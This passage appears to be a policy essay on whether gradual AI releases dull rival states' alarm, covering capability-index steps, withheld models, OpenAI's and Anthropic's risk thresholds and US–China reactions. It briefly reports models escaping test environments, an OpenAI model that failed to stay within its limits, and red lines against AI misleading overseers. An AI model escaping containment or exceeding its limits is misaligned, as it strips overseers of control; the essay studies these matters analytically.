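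This fits a pattern in laboratory research on reflexes, in which weak, harmless stimuli tend to produce habituation while strong or painful ones can produce sensitisation. A rival's stronger reaction to a new AI release would count as sensitisation only if the release were no bigger a step than earlier ones. A government that worries more about a much more powerful model may just be responding sensibly to a larger danger.

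Visible harm is the most obvious thing that could sensitise a rival. So far, a typical release has given foreign officials a product to try and done them no memorable harm. An attack or accident that people clearly traced to AI would be more like the floods and fires that Moore and colleagues exempted from their findings. Sutskever's prediction that visibly powerful AI will prompt governments to act assumes that AI's power would alarm people even without a disaster.

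Polling gives mixed evidence on whether people are getting used to AI. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 37 percent of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The figure was 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, then jumped to 52 percent by the summer of 2023 and was still 50 percent in June 2025.

Concern therefore rose sharply when capable chatbots first became widely known, then stayed level while developers released many better models. It should have fallen back if the public had simply got used to AI, or kept rising if each release had made people more anxious. People might still have become somewhat used to AI, since their concern was about the same in 2025 even though the systems were much more capable. However, Pew's question covers everything from jobs to privacy, and ordinary Americans' answers are little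 guide to how officials in Beijing assess a strategic threat.

### From individuals to governments

An intelligence agency has protections against habituation that Twitter users lack. It can run this year's models and those of five years ago on the same test, so it doesn't have to rely on memory to compare them. It can also have full-time AI analysts report the total change since a fixed date as well as the latest change. The weather studies are therefore a poor guide to what a competent agency would notice.

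Clear measurements did not stop Israel's leaders from misjudging the threat in 1973. They could count far more Syrian tanks in October than in May, but they accepted an explanation that made the tanks seem harmless. Better measurements of AI will help a rival only if its leaders agree in advance on what a given result would mean. Otherwise, they can fit almost any result into a reassuring theory.

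Specialist staff have a similar weakness. They may stay alert for years, as most of the senior Israeli analysts did in the end, but they do not decide whether to act. Leaders have many other problems, and an adviser who has warned about the last six models may find it hard to get a meeting about the seventh. Staff can lose influence even if they correctly report each time that the new model is stronger but not yet decisive, because their leaders still hear a series of warnings that lead to nothing.

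The leaders may then become less willing to act, even though the agency's assessment has not changed. This would matter more for AI than it did for Israel. Israel's main precaution in 1973 was to call up its own reserves, which was expensive but not an attack on anyone. A rival that wanted to stop an American AI project would have to consider sabotage, sanctions or force, and would face retaliation. Its leaders would demand much stronger evidence before taking such a step, so a small loss of confidence in the warnings could be enough to stop them from acting.

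Small early responses would reduce this risk and could also show the leader where the limit lies. If a certain test result automatically led to a high-level meeting, more intelligence collection or a private message to the other side, action would not depend on political leaders feeling alarmed. Israel's system made its leaders choose between a disruptive mobilisation and waiting, and the spring alert had given them a recent reason to wait.

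## How large are the steps, and what do rivals not see?

The claim about gradual release assumes that advances in AI reach the public in small steps. The best record for checking this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI uses to compare language models. Most individual tests are useful only for a short time, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each model.

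The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150. A point has no fixed practical meaning. As a rough guide, Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

### Seventeen records in three years

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 later models had each set a new record, ending with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The table below is calculated from Epoch AI's published scores.

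| Period | New records | Total rise in points | Median step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2024 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| September to December 2024 | 2 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| March 2025 to June 2026 | 11 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Over the whole period, the median step was about 2 points. The two large steps in late 2024 came from OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, early *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Together, these two steps make up 35 percent of the total rise. A foreign analyst who had watched the record rise by less than 4 points since GPT-4 would then have seen it rise by more than 12 in about three months. The premise of small steps therefore fits 2025 and early 2026 much better than late 2024.

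The size of the steps depends on both how fast AI improves and how often companies release models. Epoch found that the record has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, and that the typical record lasts about seven weeks. At that rate, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points. If companies released new models half as often, the steps would be twice as large.

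Competition also makes the best public score rise in smaller steps than any one company's best score. OpenAI's best score rose nearly 5 points, from 150.3 in October 2025 to 155.1 in December. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in between, so the best public score rose in two smaller steps. A rival state could therefore face a series of small advances even if no company had a policy of gradual release.

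Some of the steps may be measurement error. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record by 0.8 points, but Epoch's error range for its score is 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch counts any increase as a new record, and says that several models would have led for longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The true steps are probably fewer and larger than the table shows.

The steps may also be growing. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's ECI, more than 11 points above Fable 5's score five months earlier (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), although other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came out in between. Epoch's earlier trend had pointed to about 168 by then. The comparison is uncertain because Epoch has changed its statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

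### Abrupt changes in single abilities

A general score can rise steadily while one ability changes very quickly. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Claude Opus 4.8 then took the lead with 1.5 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. At least one competitor's model scored between Sol and Astra, so the highest public score did not jump from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in a single step, but it still rose from under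 1 percent to over 60 percent in about five months.

Many reports made the change look even larger. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that they compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which it achieved with memory features OpenAI had designed for it. The fair comparison uses the standard setup for both models. Even that setup may have changed a little over the year, because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reworded its default instructions at about the time it tested Opus 4.8 to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one move to the next.

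ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result "a noticeable step-function change" and partly explains it. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Its understanding may improve gradually, but its score stays near zero until it understands enough, and then rises quickly. The games are a poor guide to military power because they have fixed rules and clear goals, but they show how a long series of unimpressive results can end suddenly.

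An index hides such changes because it combines many tests. If an index is the plain average of 50 test scores, and one score rises from 1 percent to 63 percent while the others stay the same, the index rises by only 1.2 points. Epoch's method is more complicated, but any single score for general ability will understate a change in one test.

Public tests also leave out many abilities that matter in war, and small improvements in these abilities can have sudden effects. Suppose a state wants to find all ten of an enemy's missile submarines at once. If it has a 70 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding all ten is about 3 percent. At 90 percent the chance is about 35 percent, and at 99 percent it is about 90 percent. The last gain in detection is less than half the size of the one before it, but it does more damage to the enemy's deterrent.

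The search for software flaws may have changed in a similar way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The highest score on Epoch's general index rose by only about 4 points between March and June. The disclosures do not measure attacks, and they partly reflect how hard defenders were looking. Still, an official who followed only the general index would have missed a large change in a field important to intelligence services.

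Cryptography may be another such field. In early December 2026 three American government agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi was still waiting for a clearer picture of what had happened. He took the episode as a reminder that AI will gain abilities people have not considered in advance.

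### Models that the public cannot use

Mythos Preview also shows that the public record is incomplete. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing were using the model to find and fix flaws before it was available to the public. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos Preview but gives it no score, so the 17 steps leave out one of the year's most important models.

By November, restricted versions had become a regular product. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and sold Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had verified. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as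 OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

These restrictions cover the abilities that a rival's armed forces would most want to measure. A foreign laboratory can test Fable 5.2 for weeks and learn a great deal about its reasoning, but the safeguards will block many questions about cyberattacks. The laboratory knows a less restricted version exists and has to guess how much more that version will do.

OpenAI kept at least two other models from the public in the autumn of 2026. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers moved from version 6 to version 6.2 without seeing the one in between. The cancellation is little evidence of how far GPT-6.1's abilities exceeded those of earlier models, because OpenAI's concern was that it did not reliably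 stay within the limits it had been given. In thezvi's opinion, GPT-6.2 was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

The other was a mathematics model. In October OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems (also mentioned in thezvi's *AI #190*) and said they came from a model it had not released. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Two days after that report, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which may have been the same model.

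Such results give a rival an unusual warning. The rival learns that a stronger model exists and can check some of what it has done, but cannot test it on anything else. This isn't entirely new. According to Epoch's records, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The announcement came three days after the release of o1. Anyone who counted announcements rather than releases as the steps would have seen two large advances in one week, though the o3 that OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced.

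Restrictions may hide an ability only briefly. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu whose weights anyone can download. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding unknown flaws, which GPT-6 Cyber did. Still, it means China's government doesn't have to rely on American releases to learn what AI can do in this field. Chinese models give it a minimum estimate of what American companies have.

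### Research inside the companies

A company can also use its best models to build the next ones. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude directed the task while people supervised it, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure deserves some caution. Even so, this use of Claude is much closer to the red line that Hendrycks proposed than anything a customer can see in a chatbot.

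Thezvi reports that the amount of code written at Anthropic was still growing exponentially in October, and that a small team had built an internal system called Scion in five months to manage it. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising fast. According to notes by hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of Epoch's index, based on hundreds of mostly internal tests. Its scores are not comparable with the public ones, so an outsider who obtained one would struggle to interpret it.

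How much of this a rival misses depends on how long a company waits to release a model after creating it. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and a company always waits six months, its public models are always 7 points behind its internal ones, which is nearly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A foreign analyst would underestimate the company's current capabilities but would still measure its rate of progress correctly, six months late.

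A growing delay is more misleading than a constant one. Suppose using AI for research doubles a company's internal progress to 28 points a year, but the company still releases only 14 points' worth a year. After one year, the hidden gap has grown by 14 points, but public progress looks as smooth as before. Developers could then still have the continuity they rely on inside the laboratory, while rivals could not detect the speedup from the public record.

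No one outside the companies can say whether they are holding back their best models. Commercial pressure discourages it, since a company that does so loses customers to one that doesn't. Eight new models came out in ten days in November 2026, which suggests that companies are not holding back their advances. The pressure would weaken if a company valued a model more for doing research than for selling, or if its government asked it to keep the model private.

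### Arnold's case that rivals cannot observe progress

In his August 2025 AI Frontiers essay, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argued that these difficulties threaten the whole idea of deterrence by sabotage. He was criticizing MAIM, which depends on each state knowing when the other is approaching superintelligence. A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack without cause. Or it might miss a new type of model that Chinese researchers had invented, and fail to act until China had already won.

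Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. States can most easily count chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much. Progress could also come in bursts that end before an intelligence service understands them. Work on advanced AI is also spread across many laboratories and sites. Finally, spying can cause a crisis, because a state that catches foreign agents in a laboratory cannot tell whether they came to monitor a model or steal it. That state may respond with more secrecy, or with false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

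His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. It had been much cheaper to develop than comparable American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Yet R1 did not advance the frontier of AI capability. Epoch gave it a score of 139.7, about 3 points below the score OpenAI's o1 had achieved a month earlier. People were alarmed by who had built R1 and how little it had cost. The size of the latest public step may therefore be a poor predictor of how strongly a rival reacts.

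The example also shows that a public release can correct a mistaken estimate. American officials learned how good DeepSeek's model was because the company published it. Arnold accepts that China's habit of releasing models openly makes its progress easier to follow. He thinks the Chinese may still have an easier time following American progress, because security at American laboratories is poor. In October 2026, according to thezvi, OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical listening device.

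The argument is strongest for a sudden breakthrough in software and weaker for a long build-up that needs enormous data centres. Arnold thinks MAIM could work if states tracked more indicators and agreed on clear thresholds. In November 2026, OpenAI provided a new indicator by publishing the *perplexity* of its basic models over time, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI called on other companies to publish their figures too, to help people judge the pace of progress. A foreign government would still have to trust that the figures were honest and included the newest models.

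### What a hidden gap does to a threat

If a rival does not know that the leader's private model is ahead of the public ones, it may stay calm because it overestimates how long it has to act. Suppose a decisive advance lies 30 points above the best public model, and public models are improving by 14 points a year. The rival thinks it has about 26 months. But if the leader's private model is already 10 points ahead of the best public model and improving by 28 points a year, the rival has less than nine months. The rival has read the public evidence correctly, but that evidence is incomplete, so its error does not come from habituation.

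The leader may also discount the threat because the rival might not notice the decisive step in time. In the example in which sabotage had to be more than 40 percent likely to deter, the leader put the chance at 60 percent, assuming that the rival would notice. If the leader thinks the rival has only a 60 percent chance of noticing in time, the risk of sabotage falls to 36 percent, which is too low to deter. Secrecy weakens the threat here without a series of mild releases or any change in the rival's determination.

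A rival that discovered it had missed five advances of 2 points would face them as a single advance of 10. In Powell's model, a sudden shift in power can cause a war that a gradual shift would not, but only while the shift is still to come. If the rival discovered the gap after the leader had gained all its new strength, it would have little left to prevent and would be fighting from a weaker position. Discovery would be most dangerous halfway through, when the rival would learn that the leader had been moving faster than it appeared and would still have time to stop the remaining advances.

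A rival that has been surprised once may assume that the leader always has a stronger model than the ones it releases. New releases can do little to change the rival's mind. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader is hiding a far stronger model, and the leader releases another slightly better chatbot. The leader would be equally likely to release that chatbot with or without a secret model, so the rival's estimate stays at 20 percent.

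This suspicion is more plausible than complete ignorance, because the companies have advertised much of what they withhold. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI published its unreleased model's mathematics, and both sell restricted versions under their own names. A foreign government that reads the news knows that the companies have more than their public models, but not how much more. It is unlikely to relax because the latest release was modest, and more likely to make Arnold's first mistake and see an ordinary data centre as part of a secret bid for dominance.

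## Which thresholds were declared, and what happened when AI reached them?

*Capability thresholds* are levels of AI ability that a developer, expert group or state has named in advance as calling for extra measures. A foreign government that can't tell how far a competitor's AI has advanced could watch for these thresholds. A company that sets one makes a promise about its own conduct, while scientists who propose one can only urge companies and governments to respect it. A threshold serves as a threat to another state only if a government declares it and is prepared to act on it, and no government is publicly known to have declared one for a rival's frontier AI.

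AI has therefore not yet tested any rival state's resolve by crossing its red line. But models have crossed lines that companies drew, and those cases are the best available evidence of how firm a line around AI is likely to be.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three AI abilities that could lead to severe harm: self-improvement, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

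In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

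OpenAI promised not to release a High model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, the safeguards also had to cover development, because the model could do damage before it was released. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, so it committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Altman was less cautious and called it the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

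GPT-5.3-Codex differed little from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on some of the tests behind this decision. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be rated High. It tested consistency by having models attack flawed web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 87 percent of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 90 percent, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts (34 challenges, each run three times). The two models did equally well in professional hacking challenges.

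The label soon led to a dispute about what OpenAI had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework required at High against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It also admitted that its wording was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework seems to support the watchdog's reading. The phrase appears in a description of the risk, while the adjacent list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company, without that condition.

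### What OpenAI did when Astra became Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's defences and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI announced the model's broad release in *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and about seven months after it had first treated a model as High.

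OpenAI did slow down during that period. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

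The released version had new restrictions too. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and trained Astra to refuse more requests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

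The threshold was only part of the reason for these delays. Models from OpenAI and other leading developers escaped their test environments several times in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began the two-week pause after one of these escapes, so it might have paused even if Astra had been less capable.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It stopped the work that fell short of its new controls but allowed some Astra training to continue. If writing those controls counts as specifying a Critical standard, OpenAI complied, but it also judged whether the controls were good enough. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update, and two weeks later it designated Astra Critical under the 2025 definition.

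There was also a dispute about who was judging whether AI had reached the thresholds. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Changing the definition or the promise

OpenAI's original rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), differed from the later ones. They had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to Medium or below, and could develop it further only if they brought it down to High or below. Safeguards for a model like Astra would have had to lower its rating two levels, from Critical to Medium, before release.

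In 2025 OpenAI replaced these fixed targets with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better, partly because it dealt with AI misalignment inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI had not specified how certain the company must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

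Revisions do not always make thresholds more lenient, and the same revision made part of the Critical threshold easier to reach. In 2023 a model had to be able to attack "all software projects" to meet the first cyber criterion, a standard that perhaps no model will ever meet. In 2025 it needed to succeed only against many well-protected critical systems. Under the original wording of that criterion, OpenAI might have been able to call Astra only High.

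The self-improvement threshold matters most to a rival because it is closest to intelligence recursion, MAIM's proposed red line. In 2023 OpenAI defined a model as Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency with which AI uses computing power. Since 2025 the model must either be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress fivefold for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. At that pace, if confirmation took four months, OpenAI would have made about four such improvements by then, so a rival that waited for the announcement would act far too late.

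OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach even the High threshold for self-improvement. As far as is publicly known, no company had declared a model Critical in this area by early December 2026.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases in which Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, since a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a new model sets the public record about every seven weeks, so few companies keep a significant lead for long, and Anthropic will seldom have to pause.

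On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and had said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI's framework contains a comparable exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

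### The red lines that scientists proposed

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing agreed on five red lines. They agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. They also agreed that no AI should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its overseers about whether it could cross the other lines.

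Small differences in how a threshold is worded can change what counts as crossing it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives two versions of the self-improvement threshold. Under the shorter one, no AI should improve itself "without explicit human approval." A company could comply while automating all its research, as long as a manager approved each project. Under the longer one, no AI should "be able to" improve itself without human "approval and assistance." A model that no longer needed help would cross this threshold even if nobody allowed it to act.

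The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, left the choice of lines to governments and asked them to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The table compares these proposals and OpenAI's thresholds with the public record. The judgements about the Beijing lines are inferences from what companies have reported.

| Line | Declared by | Public record by early December 2026 |
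|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Reached; OpenAI first applied the label as a precaution in February |
| Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI | Reached by GPT-6 Astra |
| Critical in self-improvement | OpenAI | Not declared reached |
| Self-copying or self-improvement without human approval | Beijing scientists | Disputed; AI leads a growing share of research, but under supervision |
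| Harmful cyberattacks by AI alone | Beijing scientists | Probably reached as an ability, judging by OpenAI's account of Astra |
| Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Beijing scientists | Disputed; OpenAI treats its recent models as High in biology |
| Undue power-seeking, or misleading overseers | Beijing scientists | Disputed; no agreed test |
| International agreement on red lines | Global Call | None publicly known |

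Neither group of scientists could enforce its lines. No official therefore has to decide whether a model has crossed one, and the company that built the model has little reason to raise the question.

### Why exact thresholds drift from the danger

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to control it. A forecasting researcher described one difficulty, which the study calls the specification problem, by saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

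For example, a ban on "dangerous self-improvement" would target the danger but give inspectors nothing to measure. A ban on models that score above 80 percent on a programming test would be easy to check, but the score could be a poor guide to the danger. A model that scored 85 percent might be unable to choose worthwhile experiments, while one that scored 75 percent might greatly speed up research. A government that threatened war over the score might therefore attack a harmless project and ignore a dangerous one.

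OpenAI met this problem when it proposed thresholds for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. A limit based only on perplexity might have missed the two largest jumps on Epoch AI's index, which came from models that reason in this way in late 2024.

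Several of the researchers also worried about timing. One said that setting a red line too early could handicap useful work, while setting it too late would be useless. Another thought AI might reach a threshold that turned out to be "not that big of a deal," making the people who set it look silly. This could happen because the threshold was badly placed or because people had got used to AI as it approached the threshold. A foreign observer would have trouble telling which had happened, since a company would revise the threshold in either case.

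The interviews provide useful arguments but little evidence of how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed were not a random sample. The interviews also took place before any model had reached High or Critical in cybersecurity. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, such as compulsory reporting on how far companies have automated AI research. That would help a rival follow American progress, but the rival would still have to decide how much progress was too much.

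### How a model crosses a line by degrees

A developer that applies a label as a precaution may announce a dangerous ability before it arrives. In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. By August OpenAI was using the same label for a finding instead of a suspicion, describing GPT-5.6 Sol as a model it had "assessed at the High" threshold.

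Suppose a company applies its label when it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has the dangerous ability. Over the next four releases, the chance rises to 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent. The company makes its only announcement at 20 percent, when a foreign government could reasonably stay calm, and nothing later prompts it to reconsider. The company has still acted responsibly, because its safeguards were in place early.

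A developer can take precautions and still make clear when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, then confirmed 25 days later that it had, which gave a foreign government two clear dates on which to react.

Safeguards can also change what crossing a threshold means. In 2023 OpenAI described Critical as the "maximal level of concern." By September 2026 the label applied to a widely available product whose most dangerous uses OpenAI had tried to block. Even the 2023 framework allowed the release of a Critical model if strong enough safeguards reduced the risk. But people who had understood Critical as a reason to stop learned that OpenAI would add protections instead.

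### What a rival could learn from this

OpenAI released a model less than a month after warning that it might be Critical, and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. A suspicious foreign official could conclude that AI companies won't keep to their limits when those limits become inconvenient, and might also doubt that a government would be much more likely to enforce a red line it had declared.

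OpenAI's defenders can point to evidence that it respected its own limits. It announced the danger before anyone forced it to and made a considerable sacrifice by delaying its own research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) presents the stronger restrictions on Astra as a consequence of the designation, which is how a threshold should work. OpenAI paused training again in September. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

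The second reading fits OpenAI's conduct better. Its framework required safeguards at the Critical level, and the company added many, although outsiders cannot fully check whether they were sufficient. But these safeguards do little to reassure a rival state. They are meant to stop customers from misusing Astra and to stop Astra from acting without permission, while OpenAI and the users it approves can still use Astra's abilities. China's government may worry more about what American agencies could do with Astra than about what criminals could do. A threshold system could therefore protect the public well and still let the balance of power shift.

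No rival state had declared the threshold that Astra crossed, so none lost a reputation for resolve by not responding. If Astra's release weakened any foreign threat, it probably did so by making the word "Critical" familiar, but there is no direct evidence that it has had this effect on foreign officials.

American authorities can make the companies' thresholds firmer at home. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. California's law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so a court may have to decide what an ambiguous threshold means. In August, state attorneys general (2026) promised "decisive action" against OpenAI over its security failures, three days before the company first warned that Astra might be Critical. The federal government had already intervened in June.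 According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic suspended access to powerful cybersecurity models days after launching new ones and said the government had cited national security.

None of these authorities was acting for a foreign rival. A rival would find a threshold more useful if American and Chinese developers both accepted it, because both governments could recognise when a model had crossed it. OpenAI's November proposal could be a step towards such a threshold, but the company did not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

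## How have rival governments reacted to new models?

Even without declared thresholds, China and the United States have reacted to each other's AI systems for a decade, with industrial plans, export controls and, more recently, talks. If a long series of releases makes a rival complacent, its reactions should have weakened over time.

### What habituation and sensitisation predict

If rival governments are becoming habituated to new models, they should react less strongly to an advance at least as large as earlier ones. If they are becoming sensitised, they should react more strongly to an advance no larger than earlier ones. A stronger reaction to a larger advance supports neither prediction.

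Comparing reactions requires ranking them roughly by strength. From weakest to strongest, they are public comments, domestic measures such as research plans, economic measures against the rival, and threats to sabotage or attack its AI projects. Talks are hard to place, because a government may want them out of alarm or simply to improve relations.

The table covers about three months after each system appeared. Governments would have taken some of these measures anyway.

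| System | How it became public | What people on the rival's side said | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 and May 2017 | Two public matches, no product | Chinese military researchers linked it to American power | China published a three-year AI plan in May 2016 and a national plan in July 2017 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Free website, not offered in China | China's science minister said it would not be easy to match | Beijing's city government promised to support competitors |
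| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Downloadable weights | President Trump called it a "wake-up call" | Agencies and states banned it from official devices, and Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip |
| DeepSeek V4, 2026 | Downloadable weights | American complaints concerned Chinese companies in general | Unclear, because American measures addressed Chinese AI as a whole |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected partners only | China's foreign ministry called for cooperation on AI | China agreed in May to start government talks |
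| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Broad release with limits on cyber use | Xi Jinping called for human control of AI in general | China agreed to an incident channel and, according to Washington, to human control of military AI |

As far as is publicly known, neither government threatened to sabotage or attack the other's AI projects in response to any of these systems. The strongest reactions were economic and came from the United States.

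### A board game and a chatbot

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016, and then Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in 2017. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, the second event was meant to explore the game, but people saw it as a battle between man and machine. Ke said some of AlphaGo's moves "would never happen in a human to human match."

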